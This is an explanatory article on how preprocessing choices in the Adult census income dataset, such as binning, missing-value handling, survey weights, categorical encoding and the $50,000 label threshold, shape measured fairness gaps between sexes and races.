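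The grouping makes the intervention practical. Seven age groups, nine education groups, two sexes, two races and two incomes give 504 combinations, with an average of 97 people in each. Without any grouping, the same five columns would give 23,680 combinations, with about two people in each. But a classifier can distinguish only 252 kinds of people, because it has to predict income. A 41-year-old White man with a bachelor's degree who works 20 hours a week gets the same prediction as a 49-year-old White male surgeon who works 70.

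The bins also determine how far the intervention may alter someone's record. Calmon and colleagues allow age to change by one decade with a probability of at most 5%, provided that education rises by no more than one "year". They rule out larger changes in age and any decrease in education. If the "years" are ranks, one permitted step can turn an associate degree into a bachelor's degree, while another adds a single grade of high school.

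Whether hiding sex from a classifier reduces disparity on Adult seems to depend on which version of the dataset is used. Besse and colleagues found that deleting the sex column from the full data barely changed their results. In the published version of the 2017 paper *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon and colleagues ran a similar test on data with ten columns dropped and only age and education left as inputs. There, deleting sex reduced the disparity significantly. The two teams used different measures, but the missing columns are a likely explanation, since the reduced data no longer include values such as "Husband" that reveal a person's sex.

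The published experiment also differs from AIF360's version. It protected only sex, left race out and had 31 yes-or-no columns. Calmon and colleagues also compared their method with Zemel and colleagues' 2013 method and found that the 2013 method reduced the disparity only slightly. They noted that this didn't contradict the 2013 paper, which had used a different measure and 103 columns.

### Copies that arrive already grouped

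Researchers can end up using cut points that someone else chose. OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, has two versions of Adult. According to its page, the first version, credited to Kohavi and Becker, "is not the original UCI dataset" because some features are discretised, meaning that their numbers have been replaced with bins. The second version has the original values. Two papers that cite "Adult from OpenML" may therefore report results from models trained on different inputs.

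fairml's *Census Income* (2025), the copy in an R package for fairness research, has ten education levels instead of 16 and reduces country of birth to the United States or elsewhere. It keeps education-num as well. Unless someone has merged the values there too, a classifier can get back the detail that the named column has lost. The same applies to any version of Adult in which only one of the two education columns has been grouped. A user-made copy on Hugging Face, another site for sharing datasets, adds a three-value age group next to the exact age, which gives a classifier both.

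### What grouping does to a model

Grouping removes differences within a bin, and how much this matters depends on the bin. AIF360's lowest education group loses very little, since between 0% and 6% of people at each of its five levels have incomes above $50,000. Its highest group includes both people with bachelor's degrees, 41% of whom earn that much, and people with doctorates, 74% of whom do. That group also contains 3,909 of the 7,841 high earners in the training file, so the grouped data doesn't include the specific degree for about half of the people a classifier is supposed to identify.

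Grouping ages by decade can also improve accuracy, depending on the classifier. Logistic regression gives each numeric feature a single weight, so with exact ages its predicted chance of a high income can only rise or only fall with age. With a separate column for each decade, the prediction can rise and then fall, as the actual chance does. Gradient boosting has less to gain from grouping because it can already fit this pattern from exact ages.

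Grouping affects the link between a feature and a protected attribute in the same way. It cannot add information about anyone's sex, but it can make existing information easier to use. If women were most common among the youngest and oldest workers, a single weight on age would not capture the pattern, but a set of age bands would. Merging levels can also hide a link. Women make up 33% of the training file but only 16% of the people who attended professional school, so that level helps predict sex. AIF360 merges it into a top group that is 29% women, which removes most of that information.

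Third, the cut points affect comparisons "at equal education". Some of the income gap between two groups may reflect different schooling, and Calmon and colleagues suggest that one might want to control for this before deciding whether there is discrimination to correct. The 2018 study does so with its university column, labelled "explanatory". But people in the same bin can have different levels of education. In AIF360's top group, 14% of the men have a doctorate or a professional degree, compared with 8% of the women.

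How education is grouped matters little for the gap between men and women in Adult. One can estimate the part of the gap due to education by giving each person the average rate for their education level and then comparing men with women. Education accounts for 1.5 points of a gap of nearly 20 with all 16 levels, 1.1 points with AIF360's nine groups, and 1.5 points with a simple split at the bachelor's degree. Under all three groupings, nearly all of the gap is between men and women in the same education group. Finer bins would be safer in principle, but they leave fewer people in each. Calmon and colleagues left out of their plots any combination of age and education with fewer than 20 people.

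### Choosing cuts to balance the groups

A dataset's publisher could choose the cut points so that the bins reveal little about group membership. Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*. They call a set of bins unbiased if every bin has the same mix of groups as the whole dataset.

Their method sorts people by the value to be binned, counts up from the lowest, and tracks one group's share of the people counted so far. A cut can go only where that share equals the group's share of the whole dataset. Their toy example has eight red and eight blue people sorted by income. Four equal bins would put three reds and one blue in the lowest bin. Cutting only at the balanced points gives bins of six, two, four and four people, each half red and half blue. An algorithm then picks the balanced points that keep the bins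 closest to equal size.

Perfect balance is often impossible. On the small German Credit dataset, Asudeh and colleagues found no unbiased bins in about a third of their trials, and in nearly 60% when they asked for more bins. In artificial data with more than two groups, they almost never found any. They therefore also allow a small deviation. When they allowed three percentage points, every German Credit trial had a solution, usually with bins of almost equal size.

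They then tested whether balanced bins make a classifier fairer. They divided age, loan amount and loan duration into six equal bins each and trained a logistic regression to predict which loans were risky. They repeated this with bins about half as unbalanced. With the more balanced bins, the disparate impact ratio between women and men rose from 0.94 to 0.99, the equal opportunity difference fell from 7.9 points to 1.2, and accuracy rose from 67% to 70%.

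These results are weaker than they look. The original ratio already passed the four-fifths rule comfortably. Approving every applicant in German Credit would be correct 70% of the time, and the new classifier is no more accurate than that. The F1 score, which combines the share of risky loans the classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, fell from 0.25 to 0.18. Part of the improvement in fairness may simply come from the classifier distinguishing less between applicants. Asudeh and colleagues stress that balanced bins don't guarantee fair predictions, because several columns that are each balanced can together still reveal which group a person belongs to.

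They did not test Adult, but their measure of imbalance is easy to apply to its education column. With all 16 levels, the most imbalanced bin is professional school, where the share of women is 17 points below the overall 33%. In AIF360's nine groups, it is "<6", at seven points below. Three bins can meet the three-point tolerance: people without a high-school diploma (31% women), high-school graduates and people with some college (35%), and everyone with an associate degree or more (31%). The more familiar cut at the bachelor's degree would miss the tolerance by about a point. Cutting at the associate degree, however, puts vocational associate degrees and doctorates in the same bin. Balanced bins also would not narrow the income gap between men and women in the labels. If every bin had exactly the same mix of men and women, education as recorded would explain none of that gap.

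## How do missing values, survey weights and encoding affect group results?

One row in Adult's training file describes a married 40-year-old man with a vocational associate degree and a craft or repair job. His race is recorded as Asian-Pac-Islander and his income as above $50,000, but his country of birth is missing and marked with a question mark. Before training a classifier on this row, a researcher has to decide whether to keep it, what to do with its survey weight of 121,772 and how to turn words such as "Husband" into numbers. Each decision can affect men and women, or White and Non-White people, differently.

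### Who disappears with the question marks

According to the notes Silicon Graphics released with the data, the donors changed every "Unknown" to "?". The symbol appears in three columns. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 6% of rows are missing workclass, 6% occupation and 2% native-country, and that the first two are usually missing together. Altogether, 3,620 people (7.4%) have at least one "?".

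The simplest way to handle missing values is to delete the rows that contain them, which AIF360 does by default. This leaves 45,222 rows and raises the share of people with incomes above $50,000 from 23.93% to 24.78%. That increase implies that only about 13% of the people removed had incomes above $50,000.

People with missing values differ from the others in more than income. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) examined the 2,399 incomplete rows in the training file. Most people with complete rows were married, while the most common status among those with incomplete rows was never-married. Country of birth was missing four times as often for Non-White people as for White people. Among people with incomplete rows, many of the White people were in their sixties, but very few of the Non-White people were. Many of those with no occupation listed may have been students or recent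 retirees who had no job at the time of the interview, though the file doesn't give a reason.

From the published counts and rates, one can work out that deletion removes about 11% of Non-White people and 7% of White people, and about 9% of women and 6.5% of men. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues calculated how it changes the gaps in the labels:

| Rows | People | Above $50,000 | Men minus women | White minus Non-White |
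|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,842 | 23.9% | 19.5 points | 10.1 points |
| With a missing value | 3,620 | 13% | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Complete | 45,222 | 24.8% | 19.9 points | 10.4 points |

They conclude that the incomplete rows are "fairer" than the rest, which holds better for race than for sex. Among people with incomplete rows, roughly 7% of women and 18% of men have high incomes, a ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.36 in the whole dataset. The percentage-point gap is smaller mainly because high incomes are less common for both sexes in these rows. For race, Schelter and colleagues' figures of 10.6% for Non-White people and 15% for White people give a ratio of 0.71, well above the 0.60 in the whole dataset. Deleting the incomplete rows changes the overall sex and race gaps by less than half a percentage point because there are so few of these rows.

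### Deleting or filling in

The alternative is imputation, which means replacing a missing value with a guess. The crudest version uses the column's most common value, so it would record the 40-year-old man as born in the United States.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues first tested a type of decision tree that can handle missing values directly. They split the data at random 100 times, trained trees on different subsets of the training rows and tested them on a mixture of complete and incomplete rows. Trees trained on all rows were 85.0% accurate, and their demographic parity difference between men and women was 18.7 points. Trees trained only on complete rows were equally accurate, and their parity difference was 18.9 points, a change smaller than the variation between random splits. Keeping every row but deleting the three incomplete columns also had little effect, giving an accuracy of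 84.7% and a parity difference of 18.5 points.

These gaps are slightly smaller than the 19.5-point gap in the labels. Besse and colleagues found that classifiers make the disparity worse, but they measured it as a ratio, which can worsen even when the gap in points shrinks. For example, if a classifier places 24% of men and 5.3% of women above $50,000, the gap is 18.7 points, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.22, compared with 0.36 in the labels.

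Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then filled in the missing values and trained six kinds of classifier. Filling them in usually improved accuracy a little. On Adult, the models with the best combinations of accuracy and demographic parity were all trained on the filled-in data.

In 530 runs, Schelter and colleagues compared deleting rows with missing values, filling in the most common value, and predicting each missing value from the other columns. They used logistic regression and decision trees, with and without fairness interventions. Including the filled-in rows did not significantly change the disparate impact ratio. Prediction did no better than filling in the most common value, probably because one value dominates in each column with missing data. Accuracy was higher on the incomplete rows than on the complete ones, but only 14% of the people in the incomplete rows have high incomes,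 so a classifier could be right 86% of the time by predicting a low income for all of them.

These results concern the values already missing in Adult. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) removed values in several patterns and then imputed them. It found only limited evidence that an imputation method's effect on fairness depends on the pattern, but Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, was one of the two cases where it did. A different pattern of missing values in Adult might therefore affect fairness more.

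Both 2019 papers also emphasise a practical reason to keep incomplete rows. A bank can't delete an applicant who leaves a question blank, and testing a classifier only on complete rows doesn't measure its errors on people with missing values. In Adult, these people are disproportionately women and Non-White.

### One name, several samples

Two papers from 2026 show how much the sample can vary. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested fairness interventions on artificial data designed to protect privacy. They say they removed every row with a missing value, which would leave 45,222 people, but they report 47,621. That is 1,221 fewer than the full dataset, which matches the number of incomplete rows in Adult's test file. Their code most likely treated question marks as missing values in that file but not in the training file, which has 2,399 incomplete rows.

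This mistake is easy to make because the donors formatted the two files differently. For example, the labels in the test file end with a full stop, so AIF360's loading function has to list both ">50K" and ">50K." as the good outcome.

*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) proposes a fairness measure that accounts for privacy risks. It reports 46,033 people "after preprocessing", which is 2,809 fewer than the full dataset. That is a 5.8% drop, about the share of people whose occupation is unknown. Naidu's list of features includes occupation but not workclass or native-country, so Naidu probably dropped only those people.

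Other papers keep everyone. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) reports all 48,842 rows, while *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) drops the incomplete ones and keeps the original division into two files. What happens to the man of 40, whose occupation is known but whose country is not, depends on the version:

| Version | Rows | His row |
|---|---|---|
| *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* | 48,842 | Kept |
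| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 47,621 | Probably kept, with "?" as a country |
| Naidu | 46,033 | Probably kept, without the country column |
| AIF360's default | 45,222 | Deleted |
| *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* | 30,162 + 15,060 | Deleted |

These differences hardly matter for a gap of nearly 20 points, but the samples alone could explain a half-point difference between two papers' fairness scores. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) addresses this problem with FairGround, a software package that downloads datasets from their original sources and applies the same documented steps to each. Even without the package, reporting the row count and how the question marks were handled would help readers a good deal.

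### The survey weight

fnlwgt stands for "final weight". The Census Bureau calculates these weights so that weighted counts from the survey match known population totals. According to Silicon Graphics, the Bureau uses three sets of totals: the population aged 16 and over in each state; the population by Hispanic origin, age and sex; and the population by race, age and sex. Adjusting the weights to match one set disturbs the match with the others, so the Bureau goes through all three sets six times, a method called raking.

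The weights in Adult are too large to be numbers of people. Even if everyone had the smallest weight, 12,285, the 48,842 respondents would represent 600 million people, more than twice the US population in 1994. The last two digits are almost certainly decimals, since the survey's files normally store weights that way. The man of 40 would then represent about 1,218 people, not 121,772. This scaling doesn't affect weighted averages, but it does affect population estimates made by adding up the weights.

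A researcher who trains a classifier on every column uses the survey weight as a personal attribute like age, perhaps without noticing. The weight could weakly reflect race, sex and age, as well as Hispanic origin and state of residence, for which Adult has no columns. However, Silicon Graphics warns that similar people have similar weights only within the same state, so a classifier without a state column would probably learn little from the weight.

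Using it as a weight means counting each person in proportion to it. A group's rate is then

weighted rate = (sum of the weights of people above $50,000) ÷ (sum of all weights in the group)

Suppose a group has two women, one with a high income who represents 1,000 people and one with a low income who represents 3,000. The group's high-income rate is 50% without survey weights and 25% with them. AIF360 can apply the weights, but it drops the weight column by default. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also drop it.

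Weighting changes a group's rate only if people with high incomes in that group have larger or smaller weights, on average, than the rest. No published comparison seems to show how much weighting changes the gaps between groups in Adult. Weighting can't restore the people whom Becker's filters excluded, and after incomplete rows are deleted, the weights no longer add up to the totals that the Census Bureau matched them to.

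### Columns with very different ranges

In Adult, age runs from 17 to 90 and capital gain from 0 to 99,999. This difference in scale doesn't affect a decision tree, which splits each numeric column at a cutoff. But a method that finds the most similar person adds up the differences across columns, so a $1,000 difference in capital gain would outweigh any difference in age. Researchers therefore often standardise numeric columns by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

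Leaving numeric columns unscaled can ruin a model. Schelter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 118 firefighters who were candidates for promotion. Without scaling, logistic regression was often right less than half the time, and a fairness score from a model that inaccurate would be meaningless. Decision trees performed the same with or without scaling. Schelter and colleagues did not repeat the test on Adult, but they noted that AIF360 left Adult's numeric columns unscaled.

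Capital gain is hard to use even after scaling, because most people have none and the maximum of $99,999 is almost certainly a cap that also covers larger gains. If a researcher rescales the column to run from 0 to 1, a gain of $5,000 becomes 0.05, which is barely distinguishable from no gain. Adding a yes-or-no column for whether a person had any gain would preserve that distinction. Angelozzi and Arcolezi instead delete both the capital gain and capital loss columns.

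The mean and standard deviation used for standardising should come from the training rows alone, since in real use the averages of people the model has yet to score would be unavailable. The same applies to imputation, but Schelter and colleagues found that an earlier comparison of fairness interventions had handled missing values before splitting the data.

### Turning categories into numbers

Most classifiers need numbers, so a researcher has to encode columns such as race and occupation. There are three common ways. Integer encoding numbers the categories, usually in alphabetical order. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for its members and a 0 for everyone else. Target encoding replaces a category with the share of its members who have the positive label. For three of Adult's races, using the rates from *FairTest*, the results would be:

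| Race | Integer | One-hot | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.27 |
| Black | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.12 |
| White | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

Logistic regression has only one weight per column. When race is encoded as integers, with the code for Black between those for Asian and White, the model's prediction for a Black person must lie between its predictions for an Asian and a White person who are otherwise the same, even if Black people's actual rate of high income is the lowest of the three. One-hot and target encoding both avoid this. The choice of encoding hardly matters for sex, because any two different numbers distinguish men from women equally well.

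Alphabetical coding causes a worse problem for education. Angelozzi and Arcolezi dropped education-num, which numbers the levels in order, and converted the named levels to integers with pandas, a Python library that normally sorts text categories alphabetically. Preschool would then get 13, between a master's degree at 12 and professional school at 14, and a doctorate would get 10, just below a high-school diploma. Decision trees can work around such codes with extra splits, but logistic regression cannot. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report that logistic regression performed poorly until they tuned its settings, and they suggest several possible causes, such as non-linear patterns in the data. The order of the codes may also have contributed.

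One-hot encoding doesn't impose a false order on categories, but it produces many columns. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* has 103 columns, while *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, which follows Besse and colleagues' preparation, has 36, counting sex. Since native-country alone has 41 categories, some of them must have been merged or dropped in the 36-column version. Two papers that describe their data as one-hot encoded may therefore give a classifier quite different information.

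Target encoding needs only one column per attribute, but its codes are unreliable for small groups. If a group's true rate is 12%, the rate in a sample of 271 people will typically be off by about two points, and in a sample of five by about 15. For a category with a single member, the code is simply that person's label. Researchers often use smoothing to limit the problem:

code = λ × group's rate + (1 − λ) × overall rate, where λ = n ÷ (n + m)

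Here n is the size of the group and m is a number the researcher chooses. With m = 271, a group of 271 people with a rate of 12% would get a code of 18%, halfway between its own rate and the overall rate of 24%. Researchers can also add random noise to the codes during training so that the classifier relies on them less.

Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) tested how encoding a protected attribute affects fairness in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*. They used the COMPAS dataset on criminal defendants, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, and trained logistic regression, a neural network and gradient boosting on half of the data. Each classifier received ethnicity as one-hot columns, as a target encoding with varying amounts of smoothing or noise, or not at all. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random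 positive case above a random negative one.

Including ethnicity raised AUC by at least 0.04 but made the disparities worse, in some cases by a factor of ten. Target encoding without smoothing or noise gave about the same results as one-hot encoding. Adding moderate noise, with a standard deviation of around 0.3, brought the disparities most of the way down to their lowest level and reduced AUC only slightly. Much more noise made ethnicity useless to the classifier, and the results resembled those obtained without ethnicity. Smoothing helped logistic regression and the neural network but had almost no effect on gradient boosting, whose trees depend mainly on the order of the codes.

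The overall figures hide how much worse predictions became for small groups. As the noise increased, AUC fell sharply for Asian and Native American defendants, two groups that each made up less than 1% of the data, but only slightly for African-American defendants, who made up 44%. The disparity between groups shrank partly because predictions got worse for some of them.

Mougan and colleagues found similar patterns in newer census data but did not test Adult. They point out that encoding matters more when the protected attribute is closely related to the outcome. Their experiment is good evidence that papers should report their encoding, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on Adult.

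Target encoding can also inflate a model's scores if a researcher calculates the codes before setting the test rows aside, because the test labels then affect the codes. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested this mistake on 1,208 datasets and found that it raised AUC by 0.021 on average. Calculating integer codes early had almost no effect, because they do not depend on the labels.

### Why deleting sex leaves the disparity

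Deleting the sex column from Adult may not stop a classifier from treating men and women differently, because the relationship column still contains "Husband" and "Wife". The training file lists 13,193 people as "Husband" and 1,568 as "Wife", so this column reveals the sex of 45% of the people in it.

Predictions can differ between men and women even when a model doesn't recover sex. A crude rule that predicts an income above $50,000 for husbands and wives, and below it for everyone else, treats the two values identically and doesn't use sex. Its demographic parity difference is still 46 percentage points, because husbands are 61% of the men in the training file and wives are only 15% of the women. Merging "Husband" and "Wife" into "Spouse" would hide sex better but wouldn't change this result.

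That helps explain why Besse and colleagues gained so little by deleting the sex column. Deleting the relationship column as well would still leave marital status, which *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) excludes from Adult because it predicts sex too easily.

Naidu's results suggest that the disparity can remain without the household columns. Naidu lists age, education, occupation, working hours and capital gains and losses as features, and excludes sex and race. The demographic parity difference between men and women was still 18.4 to 18.8 points, close to the 19.5 points in the labels. Occupation and hours probably account for much of this, since Calmon and colleagues reduced the disparity by deleting sex when the only other inputs were age and education.

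Researchers can also try to remove traces of sex from all the columns at once. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) re-encodes each person's data so that another classifier has difficulty telling men from women. In four settings that the paper lists as performing well, that classifier identified sex correctly only about 60% of the time, but the demographic parity difference for income was still between 18.5 and 26.5 points. Other settings gave smaller differences, but making sex hard to recover was not enough by itself to ensure a small gap.

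A column related to sex may still be a legitimate input. Working hours, for example, differ between men and women in Adult, but they also affect income directly. A correlation in the table can't settle whether a lender should use them.

### Testing one step at a time

Most papers prepare the data once and then compare classifiers. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) instead kept the classifier fixed and changed the preparation. They collected 37 pipelines, each a sequence of preparation steps and a classifier, from earlier studies and from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Ten of the pipelines used Adult's training file. For each step, they trained the pipeline with and without it, compared the predictions for the same people in the test set, and repeated the experiment ten times. An encoder can't be left out, so they replaced it with one-hot encoding.

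One of their scores is the number of people in a group whose predicted income a step moves above $50,000, minus the number it moves below, divided by the size of the group. The difference between the two groups' scores is the step's effect on the demographic parity difference. For example, if scaling raises the share of positive predictions by two percentage points for women and five for men, it widens the gap by three points.

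Biswas and Rajan found that one Adult pipeline made less fair predictions because it replaced education levels with broad categories such as "Dropout" and divided age into bins, but custom feature changes in two other Adult pipelines had little effect. Standardising usually did not reduce fairness. Keeping only a few of the most predictive columns often did, perhaps because those columns were closely related to the protected attribute.

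Accuracy was a poor guide to these effects. Standardising columns in one Adult pipeline and imputing missing values in another each changed accuracy by no more than half a point but still shifted the fairness scores. The imputation result doesn't fit easily with Schelter and colleagues' finding that imputation had no significant effect. Their 530 runs are stronger evidence than a single pipeline, although the two studies used different classifiers and measures.

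The measures can also give opposite results for the same step. In a pipeline that standardised Adult and then compressed its columns into fewer, both steps appeared to favour the advantaged group on three measures. On a fourth, which takes into account people wrongly placed below $50,000, they appeared to do the opposite. Biswas and Rajan present most of their Adult results as charts of individual pipelines, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replicated them.

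## How does the $50,000 threshold shape the measured disparities?

The preparation steps described so far change a classifier's inputs or which people are in the dataset. Adult's label also groups a number into ranges, much as age groups do, but users of the dataset cannot change the $50,000 cutoff.

The $50,000 threshold is high, especially for some groups. According to Ding and colleagues, the median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. They describe these as national figures, but the percentiles correspond almost exactly to the shares of people in Adult who earn more than $50,000 (24%, 12% and 11%). The figures probably describe the working people in Adult, because including people without jobs would have put $50,000 at a higher percentile.

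### Rebuilding Adult with incomes in dollars

Testing another threshold requires the original dollar amounts, so Ding and colleagues looked for them in census records. Adult's documentation doesn't name any survey variables, so they used a hint in the notes to a larger, related dataset that Kohavi had also helped create. They started with the March 1994 income supplement to the Current Population Survey, for which the IPUMS archive offers more than 400 candidate variables.

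They identified Adult's columns one at a time. For each, they searched the archive by keyword and translated the codes of each candidate variable into Adult's categories by hand. They accepted a candidate only if every row of Adult had an exact counterpart in the partly rebuilt table, agreeing on the new column and on all the columns already identified. They matched 13 of the 15 columns this way, including the income label.

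Ding and colleagues matched the country-of-birth column in every row after recoding two countries, Russia and Guyana, as "unknown", so some of Adult's question marks apparently stand for people whose country the survey did record. The survey weight, fnlwgt, had no exact match, although one weight in the archive has a similar distribution. Without an exact match, the researchers couldn't apply Becker's fnlwgt filter, and their table, IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult.

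Exact agreement on 13 columns for all 48,842 people is strong evidence that Ding, Hardt and colleagues found the right source, and 689 extra people are too few to change much. The datasheet published with the data explains that the Census Bureau caps certain variables and fills in some missing values before releasing the survey. A cap on very high incomes doesn't affect who falls above or below $50,000, but a few of the dollar amounts may be estimates.

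### Why the gap depends on the threshold

Even without a classifier, moving the threshold changes the gap between the shares of men and women above it. Almost everyone is above a very low threshold and almost nobody is above a very high one, so the gap in percentage points must be small at both ends. In the table below, the $50,000 row uses Adult's real base rates. The other rows are invented, but the rates in the $26,000 row combine to put half of all people above the threshold, because $26,000 is the median.

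| Threshold | Men above | Women above | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 88% | 72% | 16 | 0.82 |
| $26,000 | 61% | 28% | 33 | 0.46 |
| $50,000 | 30.4% | 10.9% | 19.5 | 0.36 |
| $100,000 | 6% | 1% | 5 | 0.17 |

Every row uses the same incomes and changes only the threshold. As the threshold rises, the demographic parity difference peaks near the median income and then falls, while the disparate impact ratio falls throughout. Because a lower ratio means more inequality, the ratio shows the most inequality at the highest threshold. At the $10,000 threshold, the ratio passes the four-fifths rule.

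### The threshold experiment

Ding and colleagues used IPUMS Adult to run the usual fairness experiment at thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. They grouped age and education as AIF360 does, one-hot encoded the categories and standardised all the columns. They trained on 32,094 people and tested on 13,755. The total is about 3,700 fewer people than IPUMS Adult contains, most likely because they dropped rows with missing values.

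At each threshold they trained a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the predictions of several small decision trees, and measured its accuracy and its gaps between men and women. They then applied three fairness interventions, each set to achieve demographic parity, which means predicting high income at equal rates for both groups. Zemel and colleagues' 2013 method re-encodes the data before training. Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 method refits the classifier during training with different weights on the examples until the groups' rates are close. Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 method adjusts the trained classifier's predictions separately for each group.

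Accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the threshold, even before any intervention. Some variation in accuracy is unavoidable, because a classifier that predicts everyone's income is at or below the threshold is right 76% of the time at $50,000 but only half the time at the median.

Achieving parity with the interventions also reduced accuracy significantly more near a threshold of $25,000 than near $50,000. The larger gap between men and women near $25,000, shown in the table above, may explain this. Suppose a classifier is always right, and someone changes some of its predictions for women until women and men have the same share of positives. Women are about a third of the data, so closing the 19.5-point gap near $50,000 makes 6.5% of all predictions wrong, while closing the 33-point gap near $25,000 makes 11% wrong. Real classifiers lose less accuracy because they can change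 the predictions they were least sure of, but a larger gap still requires more changes.

Tuning may explain part of the difference. Ding and colleagues tuned the tree model and Zemel and colleagues' method at the $50,000 threshold, then kept the same settings at every other threshold. The other two interventions used default settings, so tuning is a weaker explanation for their results.

The threshold also affected how much one kind of fairness cost in terms of another. When the in-training method enforced demographic parity, its violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. A simple case shows how this can happen. Imagine a classifier that ranks everyone correctly by income and must select the same share of men and women, halfway between their base rates. It finds all the women above the threshold but runs out of places for some of the men. Writing m and w for the men's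 and women's base rates, the gap in true positive rates is

1 − (m + w) ÷ 2m = (1 − w/m) ÷ 2

The gap depends only on the ratio of the base rates and grows as that ratio falls. At the four thresholds in the table, it would be 9, 27, 32 and 42 points, all in women's favour. A paper that tests a parity method only at $50,000 therefore doesn't show how the gap grows with the threshold.

At high thresholds, the equal opportunity results became too uncertain to compare the methods. The test set has roughly 4,500 women, about 500 of whom have incomes above $50,000. If the classifier correctly identifies half of those 500, the margin of error on its true positive rate is about four percentage points. If only 3% of women were above the threshold, the margin would be about eight points, which is larger than many of the differences papers report between methods.

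Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with interventions that target equal opportunity instead of demographic parity, and the pattern was much the same. They left out Zemel and colleagues' method because it has no setting for equal opportunity.

### Other tests of the threshold

In a study of anonymisation, *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) also varied the income threshold. They set it at every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th and trained boosted trees on 40 random splits. The gaps between groups were largest at the middle thresholds and smaller below the 30th percentile or above the 70th. Anonymising the data made the gaps larger, but they rose and fell at the same thresholds.

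Before any anonymisation, their classifier's demographic parity difference between men and women on "Adult" was 38 points, about twice what other studies report. A default threshold near the median would explain a figure that large.

Based on these results, Arcolezi and colleagues advise researchers not to split incomes at the median, because that tends to maximise disparities. This is odd advice if the aim is to measure how unequal the groups are. Moving the cut to the 80th percentile shrinks the reported gap without changing anyone's income or helping anyone who was misclassified. Their other suggestion, to test several cut points, is better.

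The effect also appears in newer census data. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) compared a $50,000 threshold with each state's median, which was $36,000 in California, $45,000 in Connecticut and $31,100 in Utah. In Utah, the equal opportunity result at $50,000 differed significantly from the results under the study's other settings. In Connecticut, the results varied much less, perhaps because its median is close to $50,000. Fairlearn's documentation for *ACSIncome*, a newer dataset meant to replace Adult, gives the threshold's effect as the reason users can choose their own.

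### Higher accuracy for women and Black people

The high threshold also explains why a model trained on Adult can be more accurate for Black people and women than it is overall. Ding and colleagues report that an ordinary logistic regression trained on the dataset is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. They call this untypical, since models often perform worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

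A rule that predicts "below $50,000" for everybody would achieve most of that accuracy. It is right for 89% of women, 88% of Black people and only 70% of men, because those are the shares with incomes below the threshold. The logistic regression improves on this rule by less than four points for women. For men, its accuracy must be about 81%, given the overall figure and the numbers of men and women, so it improves on the rule by more than 11 points. The improvements are closer as a share of the rule's mistakes. The regression removes about a third of them for women and nearly two-fifths for men.

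A group's accuracy combines its error rates with its base rate:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy is an average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, weighted by the shares of people above and below the threshold. Only 10.9% of women are above it, so the true positive rate gets only 10.9% of the weight in their accuracy. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of the people with high incomes and wrongly places 5% of the others above $50,000, for both men and women. Its accuracy is 84.4% for men and 91.2% for women. Because the error rates are the same for both groups, the gap of about seven points comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

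Now suppose the classifier correctly identifies only 40% of high-income women and nothing else changes. A bank relying on it would turn away three in five of these women, compared with two in five high-income men. Its accuracy for women would still be 89.0%, nearly five points higher than for men, so a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that it served women better.

A low threshold could reverse which sex appears to get the more accurate predictions. With the invented shares for $10,000, predicting "above" for everyone would be right for 88% of men and 72% of women.

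### How fairness measures react to few high incomes

Moving the threshold changes several things, including the number of people with the positive label and the gap between the groups' base rates. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) varied only the number of positives to see how the fairness measures behave.

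Researchers first calculated six fairness measures without real data, using all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people by group, true label and prediction. When positives are rare, the equal opportunity difference can take only a few values, and a value of exactly zero becomes much more likely. It is sometimes undefined because one group has no members whose true label is positive. The demographic parity difference and the difference in accuracy were much steadier.

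This exercise treats every possible outcome as equally likely, including those in which a classifier is nearly always wrong. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that using only 56 people may exaggerate the number of zeros and undefined values, so they also tested real classifiers on Adult.

One experiment used samples of 1,100 people, with equal numbers of men and women, and varied the share with high incomes from 1% to 99%. That share was the same for both sexes, which removed Adult's usual gap in base rates. At 10%, for example, 55 women and 55 men had incomes above $50,000. For each share, six common kinds of classifier were trained on two-thirds of the sample and tested on the rest, 50 times over. A second set of samples fixed the share of high incomes at half and varied the share of women.

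The results agreed with the exercise. Demographic parity and accuracy differences stayed fairly stable. Equal opportunity became erratic when few people had high incomes, and the difference in false positive rates became erratic when few people had low incomes. Measures that compare how often a given prediction is correct in each group were the least stable. Varying the share of women had little effect on any of the six measures.

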